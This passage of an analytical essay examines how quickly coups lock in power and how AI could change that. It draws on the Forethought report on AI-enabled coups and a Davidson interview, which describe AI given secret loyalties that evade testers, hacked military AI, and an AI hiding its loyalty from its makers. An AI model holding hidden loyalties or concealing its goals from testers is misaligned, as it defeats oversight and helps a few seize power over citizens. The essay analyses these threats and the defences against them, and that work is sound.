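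A show of control is also harder to stage than it used to be. In his 2016 preface, Luttwak concedes that plotters gain little from seizing "the radio station" when even small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and broadcasting itself matters less than social media. In Turkey that July, rebel soldiers took over a television station and announced that they had won, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered them on air through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Plotters can still speak first, but they can no longer count on being the only people speaking, so they have less time before the first refusal.

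### Officials who must keep working

A coup is mostly over within days, but a government needs its officials every week to pay soldiers, collect taxes, issue permits and answer letters. Their inaction blocks a seizure of power, because nothing gets done until they act. The Kapp Putsch in Berlin in March 1920 collapsed after four days, during which senior civil servants refused to take its orders and workers held a general strike.

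An official given an unlawful order faces much the same game as the officer. Suppose complying is worth 0 to her. Refusing is worth 1 if enough colleagues also refuse, because the order then fails and nobody can dismiss them all. Refusing is worth −3 if too few do, because she loses her job and changes nothing. She should then refuse only if she thinks it more than 75 per cent likely that enough colleagues will join her. Officials who all think an order is wrong may still carry it out, because each doubts that the others will refuse.

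The need to coordinate favours a sitting president over a plotter. A plotter must convince officers that others will join, whereas people already expect officials to obey the president, as they did the week before. A rapid series of dismissals can strengthen that expectation even if it confuses no one.

An official also has choices that an officer under pressure at dawn does not. She can ask for the order in writing, seek a legal opinion or work slowly. These are less risky than open refusal and do not require her to know what colleagues will do. A president can respond by replacing her, and he can do so quickly if he has trained and vetted successors in advance. His advantage then comes mainly from the preparation.

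### Publics have no cycle to enter

A public of fifty million people has no shared decision cycle for an attacker to get inside, because it has no headquarters, no common plan and no moment at which it decides. Some people follow every decree, and others notice nothing until prices rise or a relative is arrested.

Strikes and boycotts are also rarely responses to a single move. Workers who stop work in June may be responding to everything the ruler has done since January. Unlike the reserve sent to the ford, their response keeps its value when the situation changes, because the ruler still needs them to work, pay taxes and obey. They can withdraw this cooperation at any time, so he has to keep securing it, unless his forces need no persuading, as might be true of automated ones.

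In the summer of 1917, the Russian railway workers' union stopped General Lavr Kornilov's attempt to seize power by refusing to run the trains he needed to send troops to Petrograd. After the Bolsheviks seized power that autumn, the union helped them keep it by threatening a general strike that would have stranded the troops gathering to retake the city. Luttwak, who tells the story, advises plotters to identify groups with this kind of power beforehand, including shopkeepers in poor countries where people buy their food each day.

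A public can act long after a seizure of power. Ferdinand Marcos seized power in the Philippines by declaring martial law in September 1972. More than thirteen years later, in February 1986, his defence minister and a senior general rebelled after he claimed victory in a fraudulent election. Within hours, huge crowds in Manila formed between the rebels and the troops sent to crush them. Soldiers refused to fire, and within four days Marcos was on his way to exile in Hawaii.

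The economist Timur Kuran explained in 1991 how a long silence can end suddenly. People hide their dislike of a regime until they see enough others showing theirs, and the number they need to see differs from person to person. In a group of ten, say, one person will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and six more need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The last will never join. Only one person protests, and the ruler looks safe. If one of the two who needed to see two others becomes a little angrier and now needs to see only one, she joins. That makes two protesters, so the next person joins, and the protest grows to nine, though private opinion has barely changed. Neither the ruler nor his opponents could have seen how close the society was to mass protest, because each person's number is hidden.

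### How long campaigns take and how often they win

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the first systematic comparison of violent and nonviolent resistance. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth suspected that only violence brought about major political change, and decided to try to prove it after attending a workshop. Chenoweth and Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

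Nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average in that research, and violent ones about nine. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report a smaller gap, with violent uprisings lasting about two and a half times as long. They found that a nonviolent campaign can end quickly if brutal repression crushes it or if the security forces desert or stand idle. Desertion or inaction by the security forces greatly improves the campaign's chances of success, and soldiers are much more likely to hold back against an unarmed crowd than against people shooting at them.

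A soldier ordered to disperse a crowd faces the same strategic choice as the officer, and a large crowd is public evidence that the ruler may lose. The crowd's size matters more than speed. In the original data, no campaign failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, although Chenoweth has since identified exceptions.

Because these figures cover only campaigns that started, they overstate how often a public will undo a seizure of power. They leave out countries where people resented one but never organised against it.

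In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay extended the data to 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013 and found that nonviolent resistance had become less successful since 2001. According to Peace Magazine, Chenoweth later calculated that under 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns had previously succeeded about half the time.

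Greater brutality does not seem to be the main reason. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, but that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become rarer. Chenoweth puts more weight on rulers who have learned subtler methods. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists three: securing the loyalty of elites, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and reinforcing the ruler's public claim to legitimacy. Each shapes expectations, since a soldier is less likely to change sides if the elite looks united and the protesters look divided.

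In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth argues that changes in the movements' structure and capabilities account for part of the decline. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Social media lets organisers fill a square within days, before they have built the networks that could sustain a strike for months, and this speed has not made the crowds more effective.

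### When delay helps the ruler

Even if publics can act months after a coup, Luttwak expected the passage of time to favour the plotters. He thought that most opposition would subside once they could enforce a new status quo through the bureaucracy and the security forces. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that tyrants would fall if people merely stopped serving them, but he also thought that people serve chiefly out of habit, and that those who have never known freedom do not miss it.

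Time can help a ruler. He can appoint judges, generals and editors who owe him their careers. People take jobs, loans and contracts that they would lose if he fell. Opponents emigrate, go to prison or tire. In Kuran's terms, fear and habit raise the number of fellow protesters each person needs to see before joining. In the coordination game, every quiet month is further evidence that nobody else will refuse, so refusing becomes harder to justify. Someone who would have gone on strike in the first week, when the outcome was open, may see no point after a year.

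Albrecht and colleagues' analysis of about 4,000 country-years of authoritarian rule provides some support. It finds that democratic transitions are less likely the longer the leader has been in office. They estimate that doubling a leader's time in power cuts the odds of such a transition by about a quarter. Time in power had no clear relation to the chance that another authoritarian regime would take over. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because leaders with strong opponents tend to fall early. Those who last twenty years may have faced little resistance from the start, rather than having worn it down over time.

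Delay can also work against a ruler. Economic failure, a lost war or a stolen election can give people a new grievance and a common moment to act on it, as in Manila. As a leader ages, people wonder who will succeed him, and officers may stop expecting him to win. The evidence does not show which effect is stronger in general. It does suggest that plotters most need speed in the first hours, when one refusal can change many minds, and that a ruler who survives the first weeks can often safely move slowly.

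Opponents of a seizure of power face a difficult choice between acting at once and building support first. A study of how long nonviolent campaigns last, reported by Films For Action (2026), found that those with high participation win sooner. Kalin, one of the researchers, suggests that activists may do better to build broad support before they launch any visible action. That is sound advice against a decades-old government. In the week after a seizure of power, however, officers and officials are still watching to see whether anyone refuses to cooperate, and a movement that waits to grow may act too late to influence them.

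## When machine speed would decide the outcome

Refusals, strikes and mass protests work because rulers need people. An officer who keeps his troops in barracks can hinder only plotters who need those troops. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters might seize power in days and then hold it without anyone's help.

### The timing condition

Suppose the clock starts when a seizure of power comes into the open. Let *L* be the time until lock-in, the point after which nobody would pay the cost of undoing the seizure. For each check, let *D* be the time it needs to detect the seizure, *C* the time to choose a response and *E* the time to enforce it. Speed is enough only if

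*L* < *D* + *C* + *E*

for every check whose response would still count, and if the new ruler can hold power afterwards without further cooperation from anyone outside his group.

As with the court orders described earlier, a check has to finish before lock-in, not before the ruler's next move. The condition is hard to meet because the ruler must outpace every check, and a single one that finishes in time can be enough to stop him.

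*D* can be negative. If a clerk reveals a plot 14 days before it begins, and a court needs 10 days to decide and enforce an order, the court can act four days before the first open move. *L* has a lower limit wherever an institution can block a step by doing nothing. A ruler who needs a legislature to pass his budget cannot reach lock-in until it passes one or he finds a substitute.

The need for cooperation also affects *L*. As long as a ruler depends on people who could stop obeying him, others can still undo the seizure fairly easily, so lock-in has not happened even if he occupies every ministry.

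### Two seizures that take three days

Within three days, the president of an invented country closes the legislature, occupies the main public buildings and takes over the broadcasters. Three checks on the president's power respond.

| Check | Days to detect | Days to decide | Days to enforce | Response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, meeting in another city | 1 | 3 | 1 | Day 5 |
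| Supreme court | 1 | 5 | 2 | Day 8 |
| General strike | 1 | 13 | 6 | Day 20 |

The president has outrun all three. Whether that settles the matter depends on what he needs on day 4.

Suppose first that he still needs some 4,000 officials to pay salaries, collect taxes and run the ports and police stations. He doesn't trust the present ones, and he can vet and install 100 replacements a day. Replacing them all takes 40 days, so lock-in comes around day 43. If he had seized the buildings in an hour instead of three days, it would still have come around day 40. The legislature's vote, the court's ruling and the strike all happen while he still depends on people who might act on them. These checks may fail anyway, for instance because each official expects the others to obey, but not because they came too late.

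Suppose that machines under the president's sole control already guard the buildings, make the payments and run the ports. Lock-in comes on day 3, two days before the legislature votes. If the army still has human units outside the capital that would have enforced the vote, speed has decided the outcome, because a ten-day seizure would have given both the legislature and the court time to call on them. But if machines have replaced those units too, nobody can enforce a vote or a ruling, however early it comes, and the president could succeed even if the seizure took a year.

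Speed is therefore decisive only in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, when the ruler no longer needs people but people elsewhere could still stop him. A country might pass through that range while automating its army.

### The Forethought report

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a country could reach that position. The report is from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that such AI is far beyond what existed in 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years.

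"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors for a seizure of power. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities that nobody else can match.

The report's starting point is that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. One of its examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office because they would not dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Automation could remove this check. It could also weaken a ruler's dependence on taxpayers, since a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less if citizens stopped working.

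The report describes five main routes to power. The last column below is an inference from its scenarios.

| Route | How it reduces the need for cooperation | What speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI built to obey one leader | Machines replace soldiers who might refuse | Little; he can arrange it openly over years |
| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Machines replace soldiers, and few people know whom they serve | Little; the loyalty can stay hidden for years |
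| Hacking military AI | The attacker disables some machines and takes control of others | A great deal; the owners must not have time to respond |
| Secretly building a private force | Automated production needs no workers who might talk | A great deal; the force must be ready before the state notices |
| A conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks, with AI assistance | People still do much of the work | Some in a coup, little in a gradual process |

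Davidson put most weight on the loyalty of AI systems when he discussed the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview by Daniel Filan. He thought a head of state could succeed just by having military AI built to obey him. This would not take brilliant planning, because "the strategy was just quite obvious". He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to superior AI would be enough without loyal machines throughout the state. He expected a leader to use such access mainly for advice on how to get loyal machines adopted.

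An AI system would help a plot more by reducing the number of people involved, which makes secrecy easier, than by thinking fast. By the report's calculation, a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never rests does 30 working days' thinking in a day, so a plan that would take a human staff 60 days would take it two. But if nobody detects the planning, *L* stays the same. If machines did the work of 40 of the 50 recruits in the earlier example, the plot's chance of staying secret would rise from about 36 per cent to 82 per cent.

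Speed matters more in the part of the argument about the pace of AI development itself. Once AI can do AI research, Forethought expects that several dangerous abilities could arrive at about the same time, perhaps before anyone has agreed on rules for them. A war scare could also push an army into adopting autonomous weapons without proper safeguards. Legislators would then have to keep up with a change that takes months or years, which is slower than hyperwar but still quick for a parliament.

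### Doubts about the report

Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed if loyal machines made up only 10 per cent of the army and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He based this on Singh's view of coups as coordination games, in which a minority can win if nobody knows that the majority objects. But soldiers who stay neutral at first may still have to be paid and supplied months later, and Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society would not cooperate with it. He expected sufficiently powerful AI to change this by replacing those who refused, but a force that is only one-tenth automated could not yet do so.

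Davidson also argued that an army will have hundreds of different systems from different suppliers, not identical robot soldiers running one program, and that it might be very hard for one company to keep hidden control over all of them. A secret loyalty could be discovered five years later, if somebody had kept a copy of the model and invented a better test. He thought these problems made a coup by a company harder than one by a president, who can claim a legal right to the machines' obedience and does not need to hide their loyalty.

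Filan suggested that fear might restrain a company too. An executive who learns that an AI system can hide a loyalty has reason to worry that it is hiding one from him, and that a coup would put the AI in charge instead of him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have better tests than outsiders and would know which ones it had trained the system to pass. But he conceded that a company with this worry would hesitate to spread its AI through an army as quickly as a coup would require.

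Nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability of such a coup. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the page for another interview with Davidson, puts it at 10 per cent over the next 30 years, but this figure is a judgement, because no coup of this kind has ever happened.

### Claude Mythos and the size of a plot

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, posted the next month on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the model made some routes to a coup more plausible. The post's main claim is that if a few people with such a model can do damage that once took a large skilled team, a smaller group than before could disrupt a state. That group might time the disruption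 to coincide with a disputed election or a succession crisis.

According to the post, Mythos makes the hacking of autonomous military systems feel like a near-term threat. But Forethought's version of that threat depends on armies having deployed such systems widely, which they have not yet done. In the post's own, less dramatic scenario, the group ends by claiming authority through "existing political, bureaucratic, or security relationships". Those relationships are with people, so although an attack on computer networks might create confusion at machine speed, the plotters would still have to persuade officials to obey them the following week.

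A commenter who claimed hacking experience doubted that the model changed the first stage much either. The commenter wrote that young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the software flaw they use rarely decides the outcome. Other comments suggested that weak states would be the first victims, particularly those that depend on a few digital systems and have poor control over their armies.

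### What could run at machine speed

Software can draft decrees, search records and sort messages in seconds. In the lecture on presidential power cited earlier, Rozenshtein also describes software that gives a president closer control of his officials. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president and nothing would happen: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." Eisenhower could not know what millions of employees were doing, and they could delay or misread an instruction. Rozenshtein argues that AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely wishes, even on subjects he had never considered.

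Rozenshtein thinks today's tools could do much of this, which makes his warning more immediate than Forethought's. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Later it used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that similar software could look for dissent. Officials are safer working slowly than refusing openly, but only as long as nobody notices. Monitoring could therefore make officials easier to control without replacing them, and could bring lock-in closer by finding the unreliable ones sooner. If those officials are dismissed, though, somebody competent still has to do their work.

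AI could produce persuasive messages much faster than people would respond to them. Davidson was surprised by a Reddit experiment in which, as he remembered it, AI-written comments came close to the top percentile of human writers for persuasiveness. A government could use AI to send a different message to every citizen within minutes. But people would still take time to read the messages, argue with relatives and see what their neighbours did, and some would distrust anything the government sent.

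The physical work is slower. Troops and machines have to travel, and each building needs a person or machine to guard it. To replace the workforce, a ruler would need factories, materials, repairs and years of testing. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 if mass-produced, but robots able to match people at every task would first need significant technical progress. AI might greatly shorten the design stage, but the pace would then depend on the work that software cannot speed up, as it did when the reserve had to drive to the ford.

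Law is slow partly because it depends on other people's agreement. A ruler can issue a decree immediately, but he cannot make a foreign bank or a provincial court accept it as quickly. That delay matters only as long as he needs the bank's money or the court's support. Taking power could therefore become very fast long before a ruler could hold it without other people's cooperation. In the years between, a rapid seizure would look much like the first invented case, with weeks in which those able to check it could still respond.

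### Defenders with AI

Defenders could use AI to find a plot sooner, draft a lawsuit overnight or warn every member of a legislature at once. This would shorten *D* and *C*. In the invented country, if software let the court detect the seizure and decide in one day instead of six, its ruling would take effect on day 3 instead of day 8, the same day as lock-in in the automated case. If detection and decision took no time, it would take effect on day 2. Both results hold only if someone carries out the ruling, which is assumed to take two days.

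Filan asked why other people could not use AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that they might have equally good AI but no control over the machines that mattered. A legislator cannot install her own software on the army's robots, and an adviser's AI can analyse an agency's decisions but has no legal power to make them. Davidson's answer is strongest for a largely automated state. It is weaker during the transition, because employees who still run an office could use their own AI to resist, and warning human officers a day earlier could change the result.

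Forethought recommends giving defenders powerful cyber tools before anyone else, so that they can repair AI companies' systems, military networks and essential infrastructure first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos for defensive work. The LessWrong post approves of the head start but objects that a private company decided which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust. The first commenter compared a model that only one group can use to Libya's radio station in the coup of 1969, a unique asset that any plotter would want. The commenter argued that the longer such a model is held back, the more it tempts plotters, and that wide release would soon make the flaws it finds useless to attackers.

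Wide release also carries a risk, since attackers would receive the model while defenders were still making repairs. Anthropic warned that the defensive work might take years, while AI abilities could advance substantially within months. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous tools with several monitored groups. The monitoring is necessary because searching for flaws is much the same work whether the aim is to repair or exploit them.

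### Defences fixed in advance

Defenders may not be able to decide faster, but they can try to avoid needing a decision on the day. Some proposals settle the response in advance, which reduces *C* almost to zero. Others keep the ruler dependent on other people's cooperation.

The simplest safeguards are rules set in advance. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI, so that deployment would be blocked if Congress did nothing. Congress could also require a person to take part in critical decisions. Forethought proposes writing limits into procurement contracts and into the documents that tell AI systems how to behave. One suggested rule bars fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising.

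Rozenshtein doubts his own remedies. A president can veto a law that restricts him, interpret it narrowly or classify the system so that nobody can inspect it. A person who must approve a machine's proposals may approve them all out of automation bias. The 60-day limit on the Iran war failed because the president decided how to count the days, and a rule about "domestic use" would need somebody independent to decide what counts as domestic. Strict rules also make AI less useful, which gives honest officials a reason to drop them in a crisis. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Even a removable rule might deter them, although it would do much less against a determined leader with years to prepare.

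Sharing authority over military AI would recreate some of the dependence on other people that automation removes. Forethought offers two designs. Many officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general has to work through them as he does now. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only after several people had approved its orders, possibly with a court able to veto them. Forethought also recommends having several independent suppliers and an off-switch that works even if the AI fails.

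The military objection to requiring several approvals comes from hyperwar. A crew under missile attack cannot collect three signatures, and an enemy without such rules would gain an advantage. Forethought partly meets this objection by requiring more approvals for larger changes of objective, so an army could authorise air defence beforehand and still need several people to order its machines into the capital. A sudden invasion would be harder to fit into this scheme. Having several approvers is also not enough by itself. Five approvers who owe their posts to one leader will probably decide as that leader wants, and suppliers may all depend on the same company's AI. Whoever controls the off-switch could also use it to disarm the forces defending the constitution.

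The third proposal is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, which would restore the check that is lost when machines replace human soldiers. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgments to their operators. If a machine refused an unlawful order, a court would not have to act fast enough to stop it. But in a constitutional crisis people often dispute what the law requires, and a machine may have only the information its commanders give it. Forethought notes that they could supply false information, or use AI to write a persuasive legal justification. Power can also be seized by legal means. El Salvador's Assembly abolished presidential term limits by a lawful vote, and a law-abiding machine would presumably have enforced the result.

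Someone then has to interpret the law for the machines. If the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, the writers gain a power that nobody else can see. If they defer completely to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup itself, whereas human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to rule the country. Forethought considers letting the machines judge what a reasonable reading would be, but they might accept a loophole that no sensible person would. It recommends an enormous effort to test unusual cases beforehand. Rozenshtein lists "law-following AI" among his remedies but says nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means.

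Refusal can also help the plotter. If 90 per cent of an automated army refuses every doubtful order and stands still, the 10 per cent that obeys the plotter faces no resistance from the rest. The designers could instead program the lawful machines to resist, but then they would have to trust software to recognise the legitimate government during a crisis and use force on its behalf. Keeping human troops outside any single person's control would avoid that choice, but it would leave part of the army slower than its rivals.
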